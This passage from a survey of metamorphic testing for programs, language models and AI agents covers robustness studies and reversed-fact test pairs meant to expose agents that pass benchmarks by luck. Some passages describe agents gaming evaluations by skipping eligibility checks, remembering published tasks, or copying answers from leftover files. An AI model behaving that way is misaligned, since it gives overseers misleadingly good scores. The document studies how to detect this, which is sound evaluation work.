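| Program's task | Planted faults | Relations found | Average number needed to close 90% of the gap | $M$ with all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a point's nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
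| Simplify a finite-state machine | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Pack items into several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Multiply sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Cover a set with few subsets | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Three to six relations were enough to close 90% of the gap. Some values of $M$ exceed 1 because the follow-up cases used different inputs from those the oracle checked, and some of the follow-up inputs triggered faults that the random inputs did not.

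A single relation was much less dependable. Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap, but 14 closed less than 10%. Choosing different kinds of relation helped. Four people with experience of the method grouped the relations they considered similar. In 14 of the 20 combinations of sorter and program, relations drawn from different groups found significantly more faults, and did so more consistently, than the same number drawn at random.

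The students' relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs, before anyone had planted any. In the matrix program, one line wrote to the wrong position in a list, and 17 of the 22 relations detected the fault.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The programs were short, their specifications were clear and a computer could compare the outputs exactly. The students had also studied the relevant algorithms. Systems that handle ordinary language lack most of these advantages, so the figure of three to six relations is not reliable for them.

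### Finding and choosing relations

People usually write relations by hand, using their knowledge of what the system should do. Segura and colleagues found that studies most often used between five and nine. Research on what makes a relation effective is partly contradictory. One early study recommended examining the program's code as well as the problem it solves, while another found that relations close to the code's own strategy worked poorly. Researchers agree more that the follow-up case should make the program behave very differently from the source case, since two cases that run the same code in the same way are likely to go wrong in the same way. An experiment with 83 faulty programs found a strong correlation between this difference in behavior and the number of faults detected.

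Li and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on generating relations systematically, 57 of them from 2019 to 2023. The simplest approach combines existing relations by using the follow-up case of one as the source case of the next. For the sine function, combining $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ with $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ gives $\sin(x - \pi) = -\sin(x)$. A combined relation needs fewer runs than testing its parts separately, and often detects as many faults.

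Other methods derive relations from the program itself. Some use the structure of its code to predict which standard relations should apply. In one study of numerical functions, relations predicted this way caught 655 of 988 planted faults. Others run the program many times and look for patterns in its results. Segura and colleagues call these patterns "likely" relations until an expert confirms them, because a pattern in a faulty program's results may come from the fault. For example, a search of the 48-hour program's results could produce the relation that a 30-hour-old booking gets the same answer as a fresh one.

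Language models have made candidate relations much easier to produce. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two. In one of these, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed relations for 37 systems. Some were valid relations that human testers had overlooked, but a noticeable number sounded plausible and were wrong. In a later method, the model checks its own proposals and revises them with expert feedback. For a nuclear-safety design program, this method reproduced all 44 relations that experts had identified and added 24 more.

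The main difficulty is therefore now checking relations rather than thinking of them. Testers can sometimes prove mathematically that a relation is valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) uses relations that follow from optimisation theory, such as the rule that adding a constraint can never improve the best achievable result. Most fields have no comparable theory, so someone has to judge whether each relation is necessary.

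### A large test on language models

The largest study of the method on language models shows how much these judgements matter. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all since superseded, on four tasks, which were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two things in a text. They ran 561,267 tests, each comparing the answer to a source case with the answer to at least one follow-up.

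The models broke the relation in 18% of the tests on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations. Because the source cases came from datasets with known answers, Cho and colleagues could also compare the relations with ordinary labelled testing.

| | Source answer matches the label | Source answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | About 53% of tests | About 27% |
| Relation broken | About 11% | About 10% |

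The 11% are the cases that labelled testing of the source answer alone would miss. In an example from the paper on their testing tool, *LLMORPH* (2025), GPT-4o received a sentence saying that glaciers form in an area called a cirque. It was then asked which features glaciers form, with instructions to use only this information and to answer "unknown" if it could not tell. It correctly answered "unknown", so a labelled test of the original question would have passed. When the tool added some extra spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque".

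The 27% are wrong answers that the relations missed. The source answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation still held. Many of these models' mistakes evidently persisted when the wording changed. Labelled testing found more errors overall, so relations can supplement known answers, or partly substitute for them when none exist.

Some of the apparent errors were also false alarms. Cho and colleagues read more than 900 broken relations and judged that about 62% revealed a real error. If the same share applied to the 11% above, labelled testing would have missed real errors in about 7% of all tests. That figure is rough, because the sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

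The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. For instance, a relation that adds a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which could confuse a careful human reader. Other false alarms arose when the software compared answers, because the similarity score it used sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing. Some questions also had several right answers. For example, one king can be both the son and the successor of another. False alarms were less of a problem when the model had to choose from a fixed set of labels, because the software could compare those exactly.

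Repeating the tests did not separate real errors from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 tests that had broken a relation, for a total of ten runs each. The relation broke all ten times in 28% of them and at least six times in 62%. Among the cases they had read, it broke all ten times in 46% of those with a faulty change to the input, compared with 21% of those with real errors. The model can answer a badly altered question differently from the original every time without being at fault, so a consistent violation is not enough to show an error, and someone also has to check that the altered question still means what the relation assumes.

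## Metamorphic tests that have been run on agents

Cho and colleagues tested language models that only returned answers. An agent also produces an end state and a trajectory, so a tester who changes a task and reruns it can compare any of the three. Comparing trajectories can help detect lucky successes, because often only the trajectory shows that the agent skipped a check.

### Final answers

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues tested seven models on 19 written problems in subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. The models wrote out their solutions without tools, so they were agents only in a loose sense. Each problem came in eight versions.

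| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | The wording and sentence structure |
| Reordered facts | The order of the facts |
| Expansion | Extra explanation that the solution does not need |
| Contraction | Fewer inessential words |
| Academic context | The problem appears as, for example, an exam question |
| Business context | The problem appears as a task at work |
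| Contrastive | Added contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions |

The identity version measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. The contrastive version is a stress test, because the added material can mislead the model and does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning. This version lowered every model's average score.

A small language model measured how similar in meaning the model's solution was to a reference solution, and this similarity was the score. An answer counted as stable if the new version changed the score by less than 0.05.

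| Family | Stable answers, smaller model | Stable answers, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30 and 235 billion parameters) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 (70 and 405 billion) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion) | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The results from de Zarzà and colleagues suggest that size is a poor guide to stability. The most stable model was one of the smallest. They conclude that larger models within a family are less stable, but their figures don't support this. The larger gpt-oss model was much more stable than the smaller one. The Hermes results were mixed, because the larger model's answers were more stable but its score changed more on average.

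Even that conclusion is tentative. A similarity score can miss the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, because a solution ending in "21 newtons" reads almost the same as one ending in "12 newtons". Each model also attempted each version only once, and a limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off models that reason at length.

### End states

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents that use tools and compared what they did instead of what they wrote. The method rests on an action metamorphic relation, which pairs a change to the task description with a statement of how the end state should respond. If the change only rewords the task, the end state should still meet the same goal:

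$$v(S_0, S_f) = v(S_0, S'_f).$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting state, $S_f$ and $S'_f$ are the end states of the original and reworded runs, and $v$ is the grader's verdict, 1 or 0. The agent may take different steps in the two runs. Two failed runs also satisfy the equation, so Gupta reports the share of runs that pass. The grader already encodes what each task requires, and the relation justifies using the same grader for every wording.

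The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The lighter level of changes swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the task's conditions. The heavier level adds paraphrases, irrelevant information and mid-task corrections. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the heavier level. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 95% to 88.8%.

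Gupta takes the fall as evidence of brittleness to paraphrasing, but the design can't isolate that cause. When a customer asks for Tuesday and then changes it to Wednesday, the agent has to keep track of the request as well as handle different wording. Gemini's percentages also correspond to only 5 and 19 failures in 160 runs, and a few difficult tasks could account for most of the increase. Each agent design had two attempts per task in each condition, and both models date from 2024, so the size of the fall is little evidence about current agents.

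One of the sample tasks also shows how this kind of test can miss a lucky success. The agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The database lists a flight for 500 and then one for 300, and the grader checks that Bob has a confirmed booking on the second. An agent that always books the last flight on the list passes without comparing prices. It still passes after every change of synonym or date format, because these changes don't affect the prices or the order of the flights.

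*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says that τ-bench's database comparison captures whether the agent "executed the correct sequence of actions", but the cancelled booking is a counterexample.

For programming agents, a tester can change the code instead of the request. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) presents 14 types of change that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. To check, the researchers applied each type wherever it fitted in three SWE-bench projects and ran all the projects' tests, nearly 43,000 in total, and every test kept its original outcome. This doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent, because the tests cover only part of each program's behaviour. But it is stronger evidence than testers usually have that a reworded request keeps its meaning.

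### The paths of robot arms

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compared whole trajectories, meaning the paths of the robot's gripper. A vision-language-action model turns an instruction and camera images into commands for a robot's motors. The usual success check tests only whether the task is complete. For "pick the apple", for example, the robot must lift the apple by at least two centimetres and hold it there for five frames of the simulation.

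The study used five relations.

| Change | Expected effect on the path |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym ("grab the apple") | Almost none |
| Add an object that should not interfere | Almost none |
| Change the brightness slightly | Almost none |
| Negate the instruction ("don't pick the apple") | A clear difference, or no movement at all |
| Move the target object | A change roughly in proportion to the distance moved |

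Valle and colleagues compared paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walked along one path and a dog along the other, both from start to finish without turning back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest leash that could connect them throughout. A synonym violates its metamorphic relation if this distance exceeds a chosen tolerance.

The study tested five models on two simulated robots and four tasks: picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one on another, and putting one in another. All 1,864 source cases had passed the success check. Each produced five follow-up cases, one per metamorphic relation, giving 9,320 pairs. The study used the same success check to grade the follow-up runs.

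| Tolerance | Flagged only by a relation | Flagged only by the success check | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

At the middle tolerance, the relations flagged 1,991 pairs in which both runs had completed the task. Two experts watched videos of 192 flagged cases, half flagged by the relations and half by the success check. The relations tended to reveal inefficient paths, unstable movements and collisions, which don't affect the success check if the object ends up in the right place. The success check was better at finding incomplete tasks.

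The number of pairs flagged depends heavily on the tolerance. Valle and colleagues chose 10, 20 and 30 centimetres because these were near the 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Under a relation that expects no change, a tolerance at the median will flag about half of all pairs, however good the robots are. Across all five relations, the three tolerances flagged 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs, so these figures don't measure how often the robots behaved badly.

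A different path may also be reasonable. In most settings, adding an object violated its metamorphic relation more often than the other changes did, but the new object stood only ten centimetres from the target, so a robot may be right to keep well clear of it. The experts sorted the flagged cases by type of failure, which does not show how many were harmless.

### Robots that succeed slowly

A longer route is easier to interpret than a different one. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, looked for robots that reach their goal but waste steps on the way. Their system, NoD-DGMT, makes four kinds of change to a navigation task in a simulated home:

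- The agent heads for a different target for the first part of the run, then returns to its original goal.
- The system replaces one action midway with an unrelated one, and the agent continues from there.
- The agent's camera has a narrower field of view.
- The materials or lighting in the room change.

If the agent had already found the shortest route, none of these changes could produce a shorter one, so the system reports a violation whenever the follow-up run takes fewer steps than the original. It compares only pairs in which both runs succeed, so a success check would have passed every run the system flags.

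In one case, an agent took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when given an intermediate goal. In another, dimmer light cut the route to a bed from 149 steps to 44, apparently because the bed stood out better from its surroundings. On average, the four navigation models violated the metamorphic relations in 31.9% of tests.

A violation is good evidence that a shorter route existed, because the follow-up run found one. It is weaker evidence that the agent made a bad decision, because the agents had to explore to find their targets and a sensible search can start in the wrong room. Wu and colleagues partly attribute one of their examples to exploration, since the detour showed the agent more of the home before it turned to its real goal.

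The test is useful for finding wasted time and energy, but it tends to miss lucky successes and can flag careful searches instead. An agent that picks a door at random and finds the toilet behind it has a short route, which a follow-up run is unlikely to beat. An agent that searches carefully but starts at the wrong end of the home has a long route and may be flagged.

### Success by coincidence

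*MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem more directly. One of its examples is an agent that misjudges a two-metre door as 1.8 metres high and walks through safely because the agent is only 1.7 metres tall. This is the strong form of coincidental correctness, with a false estimate and a correct result.

MetaSpace takes images from recorded runs and asks the model behind the agent questions about them. It then checks whether the answers fit together:

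1. The model says that the table is east of the door and the lamp is north of the table.
2. From these answers, a logic program works out that the lamp must be northeast of the door.
3. If the model gives another direction for the lamp, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Other relations use symmetry and geometry. For example, a model must give the same distance from the door to the lamp as from the lamp to the door. Xu and colleagues applied 30,300 such tests to each of six models, using runs by household robots, robot arms and drones. The models broke the relations in 43% to 54% of the tests. Five people who answered a tenth of the questions scored 0.96 out of 1 on average, while the models scored between 0.44 and 0.52.

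The researchers also compared MetaSpace with five existing benchmarks on the same runs. Five reviewers judged which errors were meaningful. They also counted errors that had caused no failure by chance but could cause one in similar cases, which is close to the definition of a lucky success. MetaSpace found 988 of the 1,080 errors they judged meaningful, and the benchmark based on task success found 35.

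The comparison is impressive, though it counts only errors that at least one of the methods found. A model's wrong answer to a question also may not affect its actions. For example, it may misjudge the direction from the door to the lamp in a run that never depended on that direction. The results show that a model can make many false judgements in runs that still succeed, but not how many of the successes were lucky.

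### Why rewording misses stable luck

Rewording a request to cancel a booking changes the customer's message but not the ticket. The airline agent that never looks up the booking therefore cancels a business-class ticket in every version and passes each time. Adding more versions doesn't help, because they all keep the facts of the original case. Exposing this agent requires a case with different facts.

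Stability and soundness overlap only in part, as four invented agents show.

| How the agent handles a request to cancel | Result on reworded versions | Process in the runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels at once, however the customer puts it | Passes all | Unsound |
| Looks up the booking and applies the policy, however the customer puts it | Passes all | Sound |
| Cancels at once if the message contains the word "cancel", and otherwise refuses | Fails some | Unsound |
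| Looks up the booking and applies the policy, but gives up if the message is long | Fails some | Sound |

Two agents pass everything, so a tester who picks by score could choose either one, including the one that will eventually cancel a ticket it should not.

Some reliability tests favour the careless agent. Gupta also made tools fail at random in half of the main runs, with a probability of about 17.5% per call. An agent that cancels a booking immediately makes one call, so it has a 17.5% chance of encountering a failure. An agent that looks up the booking first makes two calls, which raises the chance of at least one failure to about 32% ($1 - 0.825^2$). Agents can often recover by trying again, but the careful agent has more chances to go wrong and gets no credit for the look-up.

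Changing a task's wording or form can still expose lucky successes that depend on it, such as those of the agent that reacts to the word "cancel" or a programming model that remembers a published fix. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of program repair in which models did worse after changes that preserved the code's behaviour. The size of the drop was related to signs that a model already knew the original code.

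Comparing trajectories would reveal some differences that comparing end states misses. Suppose an agent looks up the booking when the customer writes politely but skips the look-up when the customer is curt. Both runs end with the same database, but their tool calls differ. Comparing trajectories would also flag harmless differences, such as reading the ticket class from the customer's profile in one run and from the booking in the other. Comparing only whether each run obtained the necessary facts would avoid flagging these, but the near-miss method already checks that in a single run.

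If the agent never looks up the booking, its tool calls may be identical in every version, and the comparison finds nothing. Xu and colleagues found the same limit with MetaSpace. The 92 meaningful errors it missed were wrong answers that agreed with each other, such as placing A to the left of B and B to the right of A when A was actually to the right of B.

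## Relations that expose a skipped check or a lucky guess

To expose the airline agent that never looks up a booking, the tester can change the ticket instead of the wording of the request. In general, the tester changes a fact that a careful agent would have checked, keeps everything else the same, and requires the agent's action to change. A control changes a fact that is irrelevant to the decision and requires the action to stay the same.

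Suppose the business-class ticket in the running example is a month old. In the reversed case, the tester changes it to an economy ticket, which the agent is not allowed to cancel. In the control, the ticket stays in business class and only the seat number changes. The customer sends the same message in all three versions.

| Version | Correct end state | Agent that looks up the ticket class | Agent that always cancels | Agent that remembers the published task and refuses if anything differs |
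|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source case | Booking cancelled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversed case (economy) | Database unchanged | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Control (different seat) | Booking cancelled | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Without the control, the tester would mistake the agent that remembers the task for a careful one.

The ticket's age matters because an economy ticket booked this morning would also be eligible, so the correct action would not change. The tester also has to change the ticket class wherever it appears, including the customer's profile, or the agent may find conflicting values.

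Once the tester has worked out the new gold states, the ordinary end-state grader can score every version. The tester doesn't have to prescribe a process, so an agent that reads the class in the customer's profile instead of the booking still passes. A reversed-fact pair (the source case and the reversed case) passes only if both end states are correct. It isn't enough for them to differ.

### Five relations for agents

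Different changes expose different flaws. Three of the relations below have published counterparts, and two are proposals.

| Change | Required result | Flaw it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse eligibility: a month-old ticket goes from business to economy | The agent refuses to cancel | It skipped the eligibility check | Published counterpart |
| Shuffle the records: the cheapest flight moves up the list | The agent books the same flight | It picks by position | Published counterpart |
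| Alter a guessable default: a change fee goes from $50 to $65 | The agent quotes and charges $65 | It guessed or relied on memory | Published counterpart |
| Make a tool response stale: the booking changes after the first look-up | The agent looks again before acting | It relied on an outdated fact | Proposal |
| Remove a shortcut: delete a leftover file that contains the answer | The agent still completes the task | It copied the answer | Proposal |

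Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks that resemble the eligibility reversal. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask a question on the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the environment or a tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong.

Shuffling the flights would catch the agent that always books the last one listed, which passes Gupta's London-to-Paris task however the task is worded. The same idea applies to the order of customer records in two versions of a shop's database, described below.

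*EnvLunch* (2026), a method for training agents to work with databases, does something close to altering a default. It makes copies of the database with some rows deleted and some numbers rescaled, and checks whether the agent's steps also give the right result on them. The agent never sees these copies, so if it typed in a remembered total, it would be right only on the original database.

The two proposals are harder to set up fairly. An agent can notice a stale response only if something, such as a timestamp, reveals its age and a fresh lookup is available. Deleting a file is a fair test only if the agent can complete the task without that file.

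Comparing only end states can still miss a skipped check if the tool enforces the rule. In an airline task that Kang and colleagues describe, an agent claimed that a customer's gift card covered a $192 fare difference. The tool rejected the payment because the balance was too low, so the database didn't change and all four runs passed. To detect the mistake, a tester has to count attempted calls as well as successful ones.

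### How much an ordinary score can hide

The following illustration uses an invented agent and three quantities:

- $p$ is the share of the benchmark's tasks in which the policy allows the requested action.
- $c$ is the probability that the agent checks the decisive fact and follows what it finds. If it doesn't check, it acts.
- $r$ is the probability that it correctly executes whatever it has decided to do.

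In a task that allows the action, the agent passes with probability $r$ whether or not it checks. In a task that forbids the action, it passes only if it checks, with probability $rc$. Its ordinary score is therefore

$$pr + (1-p)rc = r\,(p + (1-p)c).$$

Every pair starts from a task that allows the action. In a reversed-fact pair, the agent passes the source case with probability $r$ and the reversed case with probability $rc$, so it passes both with probability $r^2c$. In a control pair, both versions allow the action, so it passes both with probability $r^2$. Dividing the first result by the second gives

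$$\frac{r^2c}{r^2} = c.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.9$, the scores are as follows.

| How often the agent checks | Ordinary score | Reversed-fact pairs | Control pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ($c = 1$) | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 1 |
| Half the time ($c = 0.5$) | 0.855 | 0.405 | 0.810 | 0.5 |
| Never ($c = 0$) | 0.810 | 0 | 0.810 | 0 |

An agent that never checks scores only nine points lower on the ordinary score than one that always checks, because 90% of the tasks allow the action anyway, but the gap grows to 81 points on the reversed-fact pairs.

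The calculation makes three assumptions, any of which can be false: the two runs of a pair are independent, checking is unrelated to execution, and refusing is as easy to execute as acting.

The assumption about independent runs has some support. Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on their pairs and found an average correlation of only −0.10 between passing one side of a pair and passing the other. The models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that didn't. If these results were independent, the models would pass both sides of about 47.6% of pairs, which is close to the 45.7% they actually passed.

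Checking and execution may be related if agents check more carefully when a task looks hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with $r = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, and half are hard, with $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$. The agent checks in half the cases, but the ratio is only 0.36 because most of the passed control pairs come from easy tasks.

Refusing is often easier to execute than acting, because the agent only has to leave the database alone. If it executes every refusal correctly but still only 90% of cancellations, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.56.

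The ratio is most misleading for an agent that guesses. Suppose an agent never checks and cancels half the time at random. It passes about 20% of the reversed-fact pairs and about 20% of the control pairs, so its ratio is 1, the same as a perfect checker's. The tester therefore has to report both pass rates along with the ratio.

### Distinguishing a flaw from noise

Even an agent that always checks fails 19% of the reversed-fact pairs in the illustration, because it makes mistakes when carrying out its decisions. One failed pair is therefore weak evidence of a skipped check. For stronger evidence, the tester can repeat the same pair many times, or run pairs on many tasks and compare the reversals with the controls.

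Suppose a tester builds a reversed-fact pair and a control pair for each of 40 tasks. Both pairs can share the same source run, so each task needs three runs. The results, again invented, are:

| | Passes the reversed-fact pair | Fails the reversed-fact pair |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the control pair | 15 | 17 |
| Fails the control pair | 1 | 7 |

The agent passes 80% of the control pairs and 40% of the reversed-fact pairs. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 22 tasks on which both pairs gave the same result and looks only at the other 18. If reversing the decisive fact were no harder for the agent than changing an irrelevant one, each of these 18 tasks would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 1, in either direction, is

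$$2 \times \frac{\binom{18}{0} + \binom{18}{1}}{2^{18}} = \frac{38}{262{,}144} \approx 0.000145.$$

Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The test assumes that the tasks are independent, so 40 versions of the same cancellation would be much weaker evidence than 40 different tasks. Small samples are also inconclusive. If only five tasks differ, the probability is at least 0.06 even when all five differ in the same direction.

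*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a similar treatment of chance for agent tests in general. A test runs the agent many times and calculates a Wilson interval, a range of pass rates reasonably compatible with the results. The verdict is "pass" if the whole range is at or above a chosen threshold, "fail" if it is entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

For example, an agent required to pass 85% of the time might succeed in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The 95% interval extends from about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same pass rate, 100 runs are still inconclusive, and 200 are just enough for a pass. A tester could apply the same verdicts to pairs by treating each pair as one trial.

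Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios could cost $25,000 to $75,000 with a leading model. AgentAssay can reduce this cost with a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The sequential test needs about 54 runs on average to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. These figures assume a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one.

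Testing several relations also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester tries 20 relations on a sound agent and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming independent results. AgentAssay limits this risk with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

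### Why consistency is not enough

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, measure how similarly an agent behaves when the task's meaning stays the same. They compare every pair of the agent's outputs, give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and take the average. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. For $m$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and a similarity measure $k$, it is

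$$U = \binom{m}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} k(y_i, y_j).$$

If an agent cancels in four runs and refuses in one, six of the ten pairs agree, so $U = 0.6$.

Raj and colleagues also propose a test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent. The test is of little use for a random agent, because a single disagreement between pairs rules out an average similarity of exactly 1. If there are no disagreements, the test statistic is zero divided by zero. An estimate of $U$ with a margin of error is more useful.

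The trajectory comparison works better for random agents because it includes repeated runs of the unchanged task. It adds the average similarity among the original runs to the average among the changed runs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the agent behaves the same way in both conditions, the result should be close to zero, however much individual runs vary.

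When a fact is reversed, a result of zero is wrong. Suppose two runs have a similarity of 1 if they end with the same decision and 0 otherwise. A careful agent always cancels the business-class ticket and always refuses to cancel the economy one, so it gets $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. An agent that always cancels gets $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, and the perfect consistency that would be desirable in the control is here a symptom of the flaw.

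### Interlocutory relations: checking the steps in between

Interlocutory relations can expose a flaw even when the outcome is right, unlike a reversed fact, which exposes one by making the outcome wrong. Patel developed these relations specifically for coincidental correctness. The tester uses the relationship between a program's input and output to predict something about the steps in between, then checks the prediction against the record of the run.

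Patel and Hierons's *Resolving the Equivalent Mutant Problem in the Presence of Non-determinism* uses bubble sort as a simple example. Bubble sort sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, so if the output differs from the input, the program must have made at least one swap. If the output differs but the record contains no swaps, something else changed the list.

Patel's main example is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining some and discarding others. Suppose the population should always return to 100 members. One step creates 20 new members, and a later step removes members at random until 100 remain. A fault adds one unwanted member before the removal. The final population still has 100 members, but the program removed 21 when it should have removed only as many as it created, which was 20.

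Patel tested 48 such relations on a genetic algorithm with 100 planted faults. The relations caught 87 of the faults, including 49 of the 62 that an ordinary check of the output missed. Fourteen of the relations would have caught all 87. Because the program uses randomness, six relations could fail by chance even in a correct version. For these, Patel compared the failure rate with the rate expected from a correct program. If a relation normally fails 30% of the time, 33 failures in 100 evaluations are unremarkable, but 70 point to a fault. Thirty runs of the test set on a correct version produced one false alarm.

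The near-miss check described earlier has the same structure. If the booking ends up cancelled and the policy allowed this only because of the ticket class, the check requires an earlier tool response to have contained the class. Interlocutory relations could also strengthen a reversed-fact pair. A careful agent's decisions in the two runs should start to differ only after it has received the changed fact. If they consistently differ earlier, the agent is reacting to something else. Combining interlocutory relations with metamorphic testing is a proposal for agents, although Patel has done it for ordinary programs.

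### What published pairs have found

The best model in AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini did better on the tasks that called for action, passing 90.5% to Opus's 76.5%, while Opus did better on those that didn't, passing 79.0% to Gemini's 65.4%. A benchmark made up only of tasks that call for action would have put Gemini 14 points ahead.

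These results are from 2026 but precede the latest models. AgentAbstain has no control pairs in which the change is irrelevant, so it doesn't show how many failures came from sensitivity to any change at all. Many of its pairs test something other than a skipped look-up, such as whether the agent notices that the request is missing a necessary detail.

*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) uses SciValidityBench to test whether models apply the facts that determine how a scientific result may be used. The changed fact should alter the decision in some pairs but not in others. In one task, a researcher fixes the analysis plan either before or after seeing the outcome. The result can count as confirmation if the plan was fixed first, but is exploratory otherwise.

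The benchmark combines each of 64 tasks with ten random seeds, giving 640 histories. Pan and Chen presented these histories to the models in five ways, two of which state the relevant relationships explicitly. For those two, they also paired each history with a version that differs in one decisive value, so each model faced 640 pairs per presentation. Each task's specification states whether the answer must change or stay the same. One of the two presentations puts the relationships in a typed ledger, and four small open models scored as follows on it.

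| Model | Valid choice in the original history | Required relation holds between the two choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.0% | 36.1% |

Phi made a valid choice more than half the time, but its choices satisfied the relation in only about a third of the pairs. Many of its valid choices probably came from a preference for one answer. Qwen satisfied the relation at a higher rate than it made valid choices, which implies that a pair can satisfy the relation even when one of its answers is wrong, so both figures are necessary.

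As a further control, Pan and Chen removed a decisive item from the history, then either restored it or made the same kind of edit somewhere irrelevant. Restoring the item helped Qwen, Gemma and Mistral by 15 to 33 percentage points more than the irrelevant edit, but made no difference to Phi. This is good evidence that the first three models used the item. However, the models chose from a list of actions and already had the history in front of them, so we can infer little from the results about whether an agent would look for a fact.

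### Changing one step and replaying the rest

A tester can also intervene halfway through a run. Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in *ReplayRCA* with agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a different one, and let the same agent continue five times. They also replay the original action and let the agent continue five times. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the replacement. Without the second set of runs, they would also credit the replacement with successes that the agent would have achieved on a second try.

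They used this method to test how well 13 models could find and correct a decisive mistake. On 62 failed runs, Grok 4.7's replacement actions worked best, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points more than replaying the original action did.

The study concerns failures, but its preparation also hints at luck in successful runs. Canale and Soulis restored 65 successful runs to the point just before the agent's first irreversible action or final completion call, and replayed that action. They kept a run only if the agent succeeded again in at least four of five continuations. Only 41 runs passed, so in the other 24 the agent failed at least twice from a point where it had originally succeeded. The agents used fairly small models. Because the test changed no facts, it could detect success by chance but not a stable habit of skipping a check.

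A tester could look for such a habit by restoring a passing run to the moment before the decisive look-up, changing the fact in the database and letting the agent continue. The tester would also run a second set of continuations with the fact unchanged. If the original run contains no look-up, the tester could make the change just before the agent cancels the booking. Restoring the run would avoid repeating the early steps, but it requires an environment that can return to exactly the same state. Canale and Soulis check that every replayed tool response matches the original byte for byte.

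### How much direct evidence exists

There is very little direct evidence that such pairs find lucky successes in major benchmarks. No published study seems to have taken a large set of passing runs from τ-bench, SWE-bench or AppWorld, reversed the decisive fact in each task and counted how many agents still acted as before.

The closest example is an experiment with the retail tasks of τ-bench. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, point out that no two customers in the original tasks share both a name and a zip code. The benchmark's look-up tool returns the first customer who matches both. For 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code, either before or after the original customer in the database.

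| Database | Completed tasks | Conversations with a change to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| One matching customer | 64.7% | Not possible |
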